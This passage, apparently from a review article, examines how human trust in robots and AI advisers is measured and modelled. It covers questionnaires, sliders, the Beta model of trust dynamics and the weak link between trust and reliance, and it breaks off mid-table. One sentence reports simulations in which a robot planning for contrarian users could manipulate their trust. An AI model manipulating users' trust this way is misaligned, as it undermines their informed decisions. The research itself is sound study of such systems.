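A slider from no trust to full trust measures distrust only as the absence of trust. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume this in their model, which represents each person's trust as a single value. But a worker who has never seen the robot and has no opinion of it has little trust and little distrust. A colleague who thinks its gas sensor is excellent but suspects the manufacturer of hiding past failures has a good deal of both. The two might put the marker in the same place, near the middle.

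Researchers have tested whether the Jian scale can tell such people apart by using factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together across people. If trust and distrust are opposites, one underlying quantity, called a factor, should account for all 12 answers. In a 2008 study of 60 students, Spain and colleagues found that two related factors fitted the answers better than one.

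Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and filled in the Jian scale after each one. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. When the car behaved badly, it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. When the chatbot behaved badly, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

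A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors was clearly better, though it met only one of the researchers' two targets. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and the target was at least 0.95, the one-factor model scored 0.887 and the two-factor model 0.952. On a measure of error where the target was below 0.06, they scored 0.157 and 0.103. Scharowski and colleagues advise against a single total and recommend averaging answers to the first five statements into a distrust score and answers to the other seven into a trust score.

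Wright and colleagues, in their report for the US Army Research Laboratory, found the same split into two factors. They analysed 503 questionnaires completed by 91 people across six experiments in which people worked with an automated agent to find targets. The two factors were clearly related but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.56 after reversing the distrust answers. They describe the two-factor fit as good, although their statistical tests still detected a mismatch between the model and the data. The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", fitted worst, which makes sense because a person can be very familiar with a robot they don't trust at all.

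McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, in two studies with 270 people each, but they kept the single score because answers to the 12 statements were highly consistent overall. The split might come from the way people respond to negative wording, since all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. People who answer carelessly, or who hesitate to call a machine "deceptive", would produce two factors even if trust and distrust were opposites.

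The average scores that Scharowski and colleagues report give some support to each side:

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, good | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, bad | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, good | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, bad | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Trust in the bad chatbot was 2.57 points lower than in the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. On average, then, distrust rose by about as much as trust fell, and a researcher who only wanted to know which system people trusted more would have learned almost nothing extra from the distrust score. The argument for measuring the two separately depends on differences between individuals. For example, Scharowski and colleagues found that people's positive feelings while watching correlated moderately with trust but only weakly with distrust.

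The videos showed competent and incompetent machines, but distrust might behave differently when a machine works well and people doubt its purpose, as with the worker who suspects the manufacturer.

Separating the scores can also make small experiments harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with an agent under four conditions. The single score was significantly lower when people had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning than when the agent filled them in. With separate scores, trust was lower (4.50 against 5.16), which just missed significance, and distrust was higher (2.55 against 2.14), which was not significant. Trust was related to perceived reliability in all four conditions, but distrust was related to it in only one. With 20 people, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest relationship.

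### Changed, shortened and specialised questionnaires

Researchers often reword the Jian scale to suit their study. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI change the questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews changes to the Jian scale, points out that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. People may judge "the AI" differently from "the system", or "the robot" differently from either. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" themselves, so strictly speaking their results apply to that version.

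McGrath and colleagues also shortened the scale so that people could answer it repeatedly during a task. Their Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) keeps the three statements that best matched the full score and people's stated intention to use the assistant. These are about feeling confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it.

McGrath and colleagues tested the short version in two further studies, with 182 and 180 people. Half of the participants answered the short version and the rest answered the full scale. Participants read a short story about an AI assistant, which performed well or badly in one study and acted with more or less integrity in the other. The short version detected both differences, even though none of its three statements mentions integrity. It also predicted people's intentions to use the assistant about as well as the full scale did.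 McGrath and colleagues designed the three statements to track changes in a person's trust during a real task, but these studies can't show whether the statements do so, because nobody used an assistant.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, took the opposite approach and wrote new questions for one kind of advice. They argue that most scales measure perceived trustworthiness, which is what people think the system is like, when they should measure the person's own attitude. In Lee and See's framework, "The system is reliable" is a belief about the system, while one of the new items, "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", is closer to an attitude. Another of the new items, that the AI's advice should lead to better health, is still a belief.

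Kopka and colleagues had a language model write 60 candidate items, then used automated checks and ten experts' judgments to cut them to five items for trust and five for distrust. Thirty members of the public confirmed that the items were clear. Then 385 people in the UK each read a description of a patient and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They read an AI's advice, chose again and filled in the scale.

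Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one, but their correlation was −0.84, so people who trusted the advice more tended to distrust it less. A four-item version correlated at 0.96 with the full ten-item scale, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the full scale includes those four items. The TAIGHA trust score correlated somewhat more strongly than the Jian scale with whether people followed the advice, though the margins of error overlap. The distrust score correlated less strongly than either. Each person rated a single piece of advice once, so the study doesn't show how the scale would perform if people answered it after every recommendation.

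### The case for and against a single question

The slider's main advantage is speed. A participant who rates a robot after each of 40 buildings gives 40 answers, compared with 480 on the full Jian scale and 1,600 on Schaefer's. Researchers who use long questionnaires therefore tend to give them once, at the end, and cannot tell whether trust collapsed at the twelfth building or was low from the start. Yang and colleagues call measuring trust once the snapshot view. Two people can have the same score at that point even if one's trust is rising and the other's is falling.

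The S-TIAS results offer some indirect support for measuring trust with a single question. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.97 for the three S-TIAS statements, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between pairs of statements. One of the three, "I can trust the AI assistant", is nearly the same as the slider question, so the other two apparently added little to it. This probably overstates how good a single question is, because people answered three very similar statements in a row, after a story that made the assistant look either good or bad, and both of these raise the correlation.

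Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions because researchers rarely test them and often use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. They used one themselves to check how risky people found the videos in their study, explaining that no suitable questionnaire existed. Alpha requires at least two items, so researchers can't calculate it for a single slider. They could ask the same question twice and compare the answers, but in an experiment on changing trust, a different second answer might reflect a real change in trust. McGrath and colleagues say they will report a validation of a single question in future work.

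Repeated ratings may also change the trust they measure. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) object in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that asking for ratings interrupts the task and makes people aware of their own trust. Stopping the mission clock, as the Michigan researchers did, removes the time pressure but not the interruption. A participant who has to rate the robot 40 times may start watching for mistakes they would otherwise have ignored.

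What people see just before they rate their trust can also affect the rating. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants saw whether their final answer was correct before the slider appeared. Guo and colleagues showed people how many of the drone's last ten choices were correct. The Michigan slider screen also showed the outcome. A participant who sees that the robot has just been wrong may conclude that the researchers expect a lower rating, or may rate the latest result instead of their trust. Yang and colleagues found that trust in the program fell more after a mistake when the participant's final answer was also wrong. That could be a real change in attitude, but a person who was partly rating the outcome on the screen would give the same answers.

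An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the outcome but asking some people for their rating only when the next recommendation is about to appear. If their ratings changed much less than everyone else's, the display would be responsible for part of the effect. A third group could give a rating only at the end of the mission, which would show whether making 39 earlier ratings changes the fortieth. Until someone runs this experiment, a reasonable compromise is to use the slider throughout and compare it with a tested questionnaire at two or three points.

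### Average trust and final trust

Forty ratings per person need a summary, and the choice can decide which robot comes out ahead. Here are invented ratings for two robots over six buildings:

| Building | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 67 | 40 |
| Robot B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 55 | 80 |

People trusted Robot A more on average, but by the end they trusted Robot B twice as much as Robot A. The average is useful for summarizing how people felt over the whole mission, while the final rating is probably more useful for guessing whether they would take the robot on another one. Neither number shows that trust in A was falling and trust in B was rising, so it also helps to plot the ratings.

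Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) see trust as something that develops over time, so in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* they use a variation on the average, the area under the trust curve. One draws a line through the ratings, measures the area beneath it and divides by the length of the mission. For the robots above, this gives 68 and 55, almost the same as the averages. The two measures differ more when the ratings are unevenly spaced. If a participant spends ten minutes in one building and one minute in the next, the area gives more weight to the longer stretch.

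Averages also contain less random error. Suppose each slider setting is typically off by 10 points because the participant was careless or in a hurry. If the errors are independent, an average of 40 ratings will typically be off by only about 1.6 points (10 divided by the square root of 40), while the final rating alone will still typically be off by 10. So a slider that is too noisy to be useful for one building can give a good average for the mission. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that stay the same throughout, such as those caused by a participant reading "trust" as "liking".

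However, it would be wrong to treat 40 ratings from one person as if they came from 40 people. Wright and colleagues had this problem because 213 of their 503 questionnaires came from only 27 people in one experiment. They repeated the analysis with one questionnaire per person and got the same two factors.

Scores on Muir's questionnaire, given after the mission, were closer to the mission averages of the slider ratings in the first Michigan experiment but closer to the final ratings in the second. The questionnaire therefore can't show which summary of the ratings is right. People answering at the end may be thinking mostly of the present or of the whole mission, so researchers who want one of these should specify it in the question.

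### Measuring trust without asking

Researchers can record signals from the body without interrupting people's work, but the results so far are mixed. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-parking car in which drivers spent more time watching the system when they reported trusting it less. In another experiment, with a self-driving golf cart, heart rate and its variability were only weakly related to people's trust ratings. Heart rate also changes with stress and workload, so a faster pulse doesn't necessarily mean less trust.

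Brain responses are more specific, but no known response measures trust itself. Stites and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people watched a simulated program make mistakes. One late response to the mistakes was stronger when the program was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people expected the mistakes less. In one of the conditions with the less accurate program, people with higher trust ratings had a weaker response. De Visser and colleagues had earlier found a stronger response in people with more trust, but in a different part of the signal. Researchers can only relate such a signal to trust by comparing it with people's ratings, so it cannot yet replace the slider.

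## How does trust change from one recommendation to the next?

When people rate their trust after every recommendation, researchers can see how each success or failure changes it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, take three regularities from earlier experiments:

- Trust depends on its previous level. A worker who rates the robot at 80 after one building will probably be near 80 after the next.
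- Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles with experience. A mistake at the third building lowers it more than the same mistake at the ninetieth.

Lee and Moray found early evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Their trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. But people may react strongly to a failure because it is rare, so Yang and colleagues ran a picture-recognition experiment with a program that failed much more often, in 10%, 20% or 30% of the 40 trials.

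Participants chose a picture, saw the program's advice and then chose again. The table shows how much their trust changed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| First answer | Program's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
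| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures still changed trust more than successes did, even when failures were common. The size of the change also depended on the participant's own answers. Trust rose more when the advice corrected a mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed a right answer (1.2 points). It fell most when someone gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice. Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, in which people judge the same advice more harshly when the outcome is bad. Another possibility is that people who switched their answer trusted the program more at that moment, so their trust could drop further.

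The program's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these changes. People ended up trusting the less reliable program less because it failed more often.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang built the three regularities into a model of one person's trust. The model has two running totals, *a* for good experience with the robot and *b* for bad experience, and works like this:

1. Predicted trust is *a* / (*a* + *b*).
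2. After a success, add *s* to *a*.
3. After a failure, add *f* to *b*.

Each person has their own starting totals and values of *s* and *f*. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. The distribution's average is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and it narrows as the totals grow.

Suppose a rescue worker has *s* = 2 and *f* = 4, and starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, so their trust is 0.60. The robot's first recommendation is right, which raises *a* to 8 and trust to 8/12, or 0.67. The second is wrong, which raises *b* to 8 and lowers trust to 8/16, or 0.50, below its starting value.

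Trust changes less as results accumulate because the model adds each new result to a larger total. A worker with *a* = 60 and *b* = 40 also has a trust of 0.60, but a success would raise it only to 0.61 and a failure would lower it only to 0.58.

A success can change trust more than a failure does, even when *f* is twice *s*. If the worker starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, their trust is 0.20. A success raises it by 0.13, while a failure lowers it by only 0.06 because it is already low.

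When trust is high, a failure changes it more than a success does, even if both have equal weight. For example, if *s* = *f* = 2 and trust is 0.80, with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a success adds 0.03 and a failure takes away 0.13. So a larger drop after failures does not prove that people give failures more weight. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust fell about three times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. Average trust at the end was about 0.7, and at that level equal weights alone would make the falls about 2.3 times as large as the rises. People may therefore give failures less extra weight than the raw changes suggest.

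### Where trust settles

The model also predicts where trust will end up. Call the robot's reliability *r*. After a large number of recommendations, *n*, the robot has succeeded about *rn* times and failed about (1 − *r*)*n* times. The good total has grown by *rns* and the bad total by (1 − *r*)*nf*. The starting totals are now too small to matter, and *n* cancels out, which leaves:

long-run trust = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

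For a robot with a reliability of 0.8 and the worker's weights of 2 for successes and 4 for failures, this is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.8), or 0.67. With equal weights, it would be 0.8, the same as the robot's reliability. If someone gives failures more weight than successes, their trust will stay below that level however long they work with the robot.

The final ratings in the experiment by Yang and colleagues can be compared with these predictions:

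| Program's reliability | Predicted trust, equal weights | Predicted trust, failures count double | Average trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Average trust was below reliability in all three groups. If trust had settled within the 40 trials, a failure counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This comparison is rough because 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle, and a slider rating is not necessarily a probability.

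### How well the model predicts ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on trust ratings that Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues had collected from 39 people for their 2017 paper. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from an automatic detector. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so they had a reason to use the detector's alerts. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

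To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data to estimate which starting totals and weights were likely. They then adjusted these estimates using the person's first 10 ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a scale of 100. It fell to 0.059 when they used every second rating and rose to 0.085 when they used only every twenty-fifth.

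The Beta model was compared with two older ones. Lee and Moray's time-series model adds up the previous level of trust, the system's performance and any faults, each with a fixed weight (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden state and infers it from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, such as stepping in to take control. The time-series model's error was 0.101 and OPTIMo's was 0.139.

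These comparisons probably overstate the Beta model's advantage. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the detector's performance, so OPTIMo lacked the behavioural data it was designed to use. They also didn't test the simplest prediction, that trust will stay at the last reported rating. Most participants' trust settled during the experiment, so that prediction might also have been accurate.

The model was less accurate in the 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues, in which 45 people searched 100 houses. Its typical error was 0.127, even though the researchers used the first 20 ratings and every fifth one after that. As in the later Michigan missions, they judged each recommendation's success by the reward for following it.

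One likely reason is that Bhat and colleagues used the same weights on health and time to calculate every participant's reward. A participant who cared more about time than those weights implied may have considered an outcome a failure when the model treated it as a success. An error of about 13 points is also larger than the average changes of 1 to 5 points in the picture-recognition experiment. The tasks were different, but this suggests that the model predicts someone's general level of trust better than it predicts how one recommendation will change it.

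### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Guo and Yang noticed that some people's ratings didn't follow the model. They sorted the participants with k-means clustering, which groups people who have similar scores. The two scores were the model's error for that person and the average logarithm of their trust ratings, which picks out people who stay close to zero. They found three groups:

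- **Bayesian decision makers** changed their trust in line with the robot's record and then settled, as the model predicts.
- **Oscillators** had ratings that kept swinging up and down.
- **Disbelievers** had low trust throughout. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

The name "Bayesian" is only loosely accurate. Most participants gave the robot's failures more weight than its successes, whereas someone who used Bayes' rule to estimate its reliability would weight them equally.

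Bhat and colleagues found the same three groups among their 45 participants, but they sorted people by the same two scores. Anyone whose ratings the model predicts badly is likely to be called an oscillator, whatever the reason. A participant who moves the slider carelessly could be in the same group as one who thinks hard about every recommendation but cares about something the model leaves out.

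Bhat and colleagues also looked for differences in personality. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before the mission than either of the other groups, and they were less extraverted than the oscillators. The paper's summary also describes them as less agreeable, but the comparisons with each of the other groups just missed significance. The overall difference between the groups in their general tendency to trust automation also just missed significance.

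The difference in expectations has the best support. The researchers measured eight traits, so there was a fair chance that at least one would differ by luck. After a strict correction for eight tests, only the difference in expectations would still be significant, and barely so. It also makes sense that people who expect little from automation would report little trust in it.

The oscillators were more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers. Participants reported their frustration after the mission, so it isn't clear whether unsteady trust made the work frustrating or frustration made people react more strongly to each result.

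Each person also completed only one mission, so these groups may not reflect lasting traits. A disbeliever might trust a different robot, or the same robot in a different task. Researchers could test this by having the same people work with two unrelated robots and checking whether they fall into the same group both times.

### Averaging one's own estimate with the advice

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) offers an apparently simpler account. The researchers asked 89 people to estimate how much of a display was blue and how much orange. Participants then saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and learned the true answer.

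The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. If someone first estimates 50% blue, the program recommends 60% and they settle on 54%, they have moved 4 of the 10 points, so the weight of advice is 0.4. This is a measure of reliance, and only an indirect measure of trust.

The "averaging" in the title means averaging a person's own estimate with the advice in a single trial. The experiment didn't show that people average the program's past results. The Beta model with equal weights is closer to averaging past results, since it gives the robot's success rate adjusted for the person's starting totals. The two accounts are compatible, because a person could use the robot's record to decide how much weight to give its advice when averaging it with their own estimate.

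Love and colleagues examined whether the weight people give the program's advice changes when it is far from their own estimate, which might make some people doubt the program and others doubt themselves. A constant weight best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first part of the experiment and 50 in the last part. It best described only 36 in both parts, so fewer than half clearly used simple averaging throughout.

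The experiment also tested whether reliance recovers after a bad spell. The advice was accurate at first, then much less accurate, then as accurate as before:

| Phase | Average error of the advice | Error of first estimate | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 0.75 | 3.06 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate advice | 5.00 | 2.91 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

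People relied on the advice less in the last phase than in the first, although it was just as accurate. Their own first estimates had improved slightly, which gave them some reason to rely on it less. But their second estimates were worse than in the first phase, so they had reduced their reliance too much.

Love and colleagues suggest why trust is easier to lose than to regain. If a worker believes a robot is always accurate, one large error is strong evidence against that belief. A worker who believes the robot is erratic learns much less from one good recommendation, because even an erratic robot is sometimes right. People could therefore react more to failures without being especially upset by them.

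### When the robot gets better or worse

The Beta model assumes that the robot's reliability stays the same, but a robot may improve with a software update or get worse as its sensors wear out. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) studied changing reliability over 300 trials in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Ninety-eight people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with advice from a program. The program's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group, by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

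The Beta model makes a clear prediction here. It only counts successes and failures, so their order has no effect on the final level of trust. Both groups received 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones. With the rescue worker's starting totals and weights, predicted trust after each block is:

| Block | Rising reliability | Predicted trust | Falling reliability | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
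| 1 | 50% | 0.35 | 100% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.39 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.43 | 80% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.48 | 70% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.54 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 |

When reliability fell, people's reported trust started high and then declined, roughly as the model predicts. But trust also declined when reliability rose, even though people's answers became more accurate and they were apparently using the program's advice more successfully.

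This was a hard test for the model because participants never learned whether the program had been right. They often couldn't tell on their own either, since the colours were split 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. Trust followed reliability more closely among people with more self-confidence, perhaps because they felt able to judge the advice themselves.

In a second experiment, 49 people used a program whose accuracy rose from 70% to 100%. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough, and suggest about 70% as a guide.

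The evidence for that threshold is weak. In the first block, people with the 70% program trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% program. If a bad first impression had held back the earlier group's trust, that group should have trusted its program less. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

Two follow-ups from the same laboratory found that trust barely changed. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Among the 80 people they analysed, use of the advice rose and fell with its reliability, but trust didn't change significantly.

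Participants in that study received no feedback either, but Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. The group that started with the reliable program trusted it more throughout, but trust stayed flat in both groups, whereas the Beta model predicts that their trust levels would have moved closer together. The difference between the groups may be less certain than it looks, because the reported test seems to count repeated ratings from the same person as separate evidence, but that wouldn't explain why trust didn't follow reliability.

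People may find gradual changes in a robot's reliability hard to notice. A robot that is right 70% of the time will get at least 8 of its next 10 recommendations right in 38% of cases, so it is hard to tell from a short run whether it has improved to 80%. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that people's observations of reliability changes differed from those expected from the underlying probabilities.

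A model in which old experience fades would fit the flat ratings in the study with feedback even less well than the Beta model does. In Gao and Lee's model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, trust moves part of the way towards the person's current belief about the automation after each step. If trust moved 10% of the way each time and people recognised that the program had become perfect, it would recover almost completely within the last 50 trials. The flat ratings look more as though people formed an early judgment and stopped revising it.

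People in the experiment by Love and colleagues did respond when the advice became worse and then better. The advice changed suddenly and by a large amount, which would have made the change easier to notice. The choice of measure could also explain the response, because Love and colleagues measured how far people followed the advice, and Holland, Perry and Neyedli found that people's use of advice can change with its reliability while their trust ratings stay the same. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing a robot's reliability suddenly for some people and gradually for others, and recording both trust ratings and choices.

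## Do people who report more trust accept more of the advice?

The split that Holland and colleagues found between trust ratings and use of advice conflicts with an assumption built into the Michigan robots, which chose their recommendations partly by predicting whether the participant would follow them. Bhat and colleagues based the prediction on this formula:

chance of accepting = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

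Here *t* is the person's trust, from 0 to 1. With probability *t*, the person does what the robot recommends. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and their choice matches the recommendation with probability *q*. A rescue worker who has a trust of 0.6 and would have agreed with half of the recommendations anyway accepts 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80% of them.

Bhat and colleagues assumed that people behave according to the formula and built it into their simulated people, so the simulations can't confirm it.

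Under this formula, trust affects acceptance less when the person and the robot usually agree. An extra 10 points of trust adds 5 points of acceptance if *q* is 0.5, but only 1 point if *q* is 0.9. Someone who would have agreed with 90% of the recommendations will accept between 90% and 100% of them, however much they trust the robot.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) also considers people who tend to do the opposite of what a robot recommends when they distrust it. According to Bhat and colleagues, simulations showed that a robot planning for such people could manipulate their trust unless its designers also rewarded it for gaining trust.

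The Michigan averages give a rough idea of what the formula implies. Solving it for *q* gives (acceptance − trust) / (1 − trust):

| Mission | Average trust | Acceptance rate | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, non-learner | 0.73 | 90% | 0.63 |
| Experiment 1, non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 88% | 0.59 |
| Experiment 1, adaptive learner | 0.72 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Experiment 2, non-learner | 0.42 | 70% | 0.49 |
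| Experiment 2, non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 72% | 0.49 |
| Experiment 2, adaptive learner | 0.65 | 89% | 0.69 |

In Experiment 2, people accepted about 28 of the non-learner's 40 recommendations and about 36 of the adaptive learner's. According to the formula, both trust and *q* contributed to the increase. People would have accepted about 33 recommendations if only trust had risen, from 0.42 to 0.65, or if only *q* had risen, from 0.49 to 0.69. One would expect a higher *q* from a robot that learns what a person tends to do and then recommends it.

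The averages would also fit if trust had no effect on people's choices. In that case, *q* would equal the acceptance rate, 0.70 for one robot and 0.89 for the other. Since nobody measured *q*, the formula can fit any acceptance rate at or above the trust rating.

### Agreement is not influence

Researchers can measure *q* by asking people for a choice before showing them the advice. Suppose two rescue workers each search 100 buildings. Worker A's first choice matches the robot's recommendation at 70 buildings, and she switches to it at 12 of the other 30, so she accepts 82 recommendations. Worker B's first choice matches at 50 buildings, and he switches at 25 of the other 50, so he accepts 75. Worker A accepts more recommendations, but the robot influences Worker B more, because he switches in 50% of his disagreements with the robot and she switches in 40% of hers.

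The Michigan formula implies that this switching rate should equal the person's trust, *t*, and this can be tested. When the person's own choice differs from the recommendation, they accept the recommendation only if they follow the robot, which has probability *t* in the formula. Someone with a trust of 0.65 should therefore switch in 65% of disagreements, however often they and the robot agree.

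Holland and colleagues measured this switching rate in their colour-judging task. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block for the group whose program was improving and fell by about 3 points per block for the group whose program was getting worse. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, so the formula would predict no change in switching.

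People's switching rate could rise with reliability in this way even if they didn't notice the program improving or change how they treated it. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the program disagrees, they switch 50% of the time if their first answer is wrong and 30% of the time if it is right, because they tend to be less sure of wrong answers. If the program is always right, the two disagree only when the person is wrong, so the switching rate is 50%. If the program is right half the time, the person's first answer is right in 70% of disagreements, and the switching rate falls to 36%. That is a change of about 3 points per block, close to what Holland and colleagues found.

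Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also recorded first answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two possible answers, and then answered those five again. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

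These results are rates of persuasion, though Jones and colleagues describe them as differences in how much people "trust" the chatbots. A person might change an answer because they trust the chatbot or because its argument sounded good. The exit survey, which asked people directly about their trust, is a better measure of it.

Asking for a first choice may make people more reluctant to change it, and Holland and colleagues suspect that it may also affect how people see the advice. A switching rate also leaves out advice that makes someone surer of what they had already decided. Jones and colleagues could detect some of this because they asked people how confident they were before and after the conversation.

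### The correlation across people is low

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and how often people used the automation or agreed with it. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, and Patton gives their weighted average as 0.15.

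A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Suppose half of the people in a study accept a piece of advice, and a researcher splits everyone into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. If the correlation between the two groupings is 0.15, about 57% of the more trusting half accept the advice, compared with about 43% of the less trusting half. A person's trust rating alone would therefore predict their choice only slightly better than a coin toss.

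The average is a little uncertain. Patton reports it as 0.13 in the discussion, but weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives 0.16. A 2020 study by Chien and colleagues accounts for five of the 25 correlations and about half of the total weight. Without it, the weighted average falls to 0.10. Patton also notes that one study reported a significant correlation with reliance on all-clears but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation with compliance, an omission that may have raised the average slightly.

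Small samples explain the extreme correlations, but the average is low even in larger samples. The correlation of 0.71 comes from only six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so it is a very imprecise estimate of the true correlation. The lowest correlation, −0.23, comes from 18 people. The 15 correlations from samples of at least 58 people range from −0.22 to 0.45, with a weighted average of 0.17.

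Measurement error probably lowers the correlation too, but only severe error could account for the whole result. If random error made up 30% of the variation in both trust ratings and reliance, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. Random error would have to make up 70% of the variation in both to bring it down to 0.15.

Another reason is that many of the studies counted how often people agreed with the advice. If people would have agreed with most of it anyway, differences in trust can have little effect on the count. A study that looks only at people who initially disagreed with the advice should find a stronger correlation, and the health-advice study by Kopka and colleagues did. Of its 385 participants, 146 first chose a different level of care from the one the AI then recommended. Among these people, trust on the new TAIGHA scale correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's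 advice (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49). The correlation was 0.24 for the Jian scale and only 0.07 for a scale of general willingness to trust technology.

The correlation of 0.35 may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour, because participants filled in the scale after making their final choice. Someone who has just followed the AI's advice has a reason to report feeling comfortable about following it. But each participant made only one decision with the AI's advice, and a single yes-or-no choice is a noisy measure of a person's tendency to rely on advice. The correlation might have been higher with more decisions per person.

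A study of AI fact-checking reports a still higher figure, but its results are inconsistent. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged eight claims and decided each time whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. Trust and use of the verdict correlated at 0.425 across all participants, but at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups that made up the sample. Combining groups can turn negative correlations into a positive one only if the groups differ greatly in both trust and use. These groups used the verdict 52%, 58% and 54% of the time, and their trust didn't differ significantly. At least one of the figures is therefore almost certainly wrong, so the study isn't evidence either way.

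*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the same figures but calls the trust score "subjective reliance". The score still comes from a questionnaire, so the new name makes an attitude sound like a behaviour.

### One person's trust can rise and fall with their reliance

A low correlation across people doesn't mean that a person's reliance stays the same when their trust changes. Here are invented figures for three workers who each use an unreliable robot and then a reliable one:

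| Worker | Trust, unreliable robot | Acceptance, unreliable robot | Trust, reliable robot | Acceptance, reliable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 65% | 50 | 75% |
| B | 50 | 50% | 70 | 60% |
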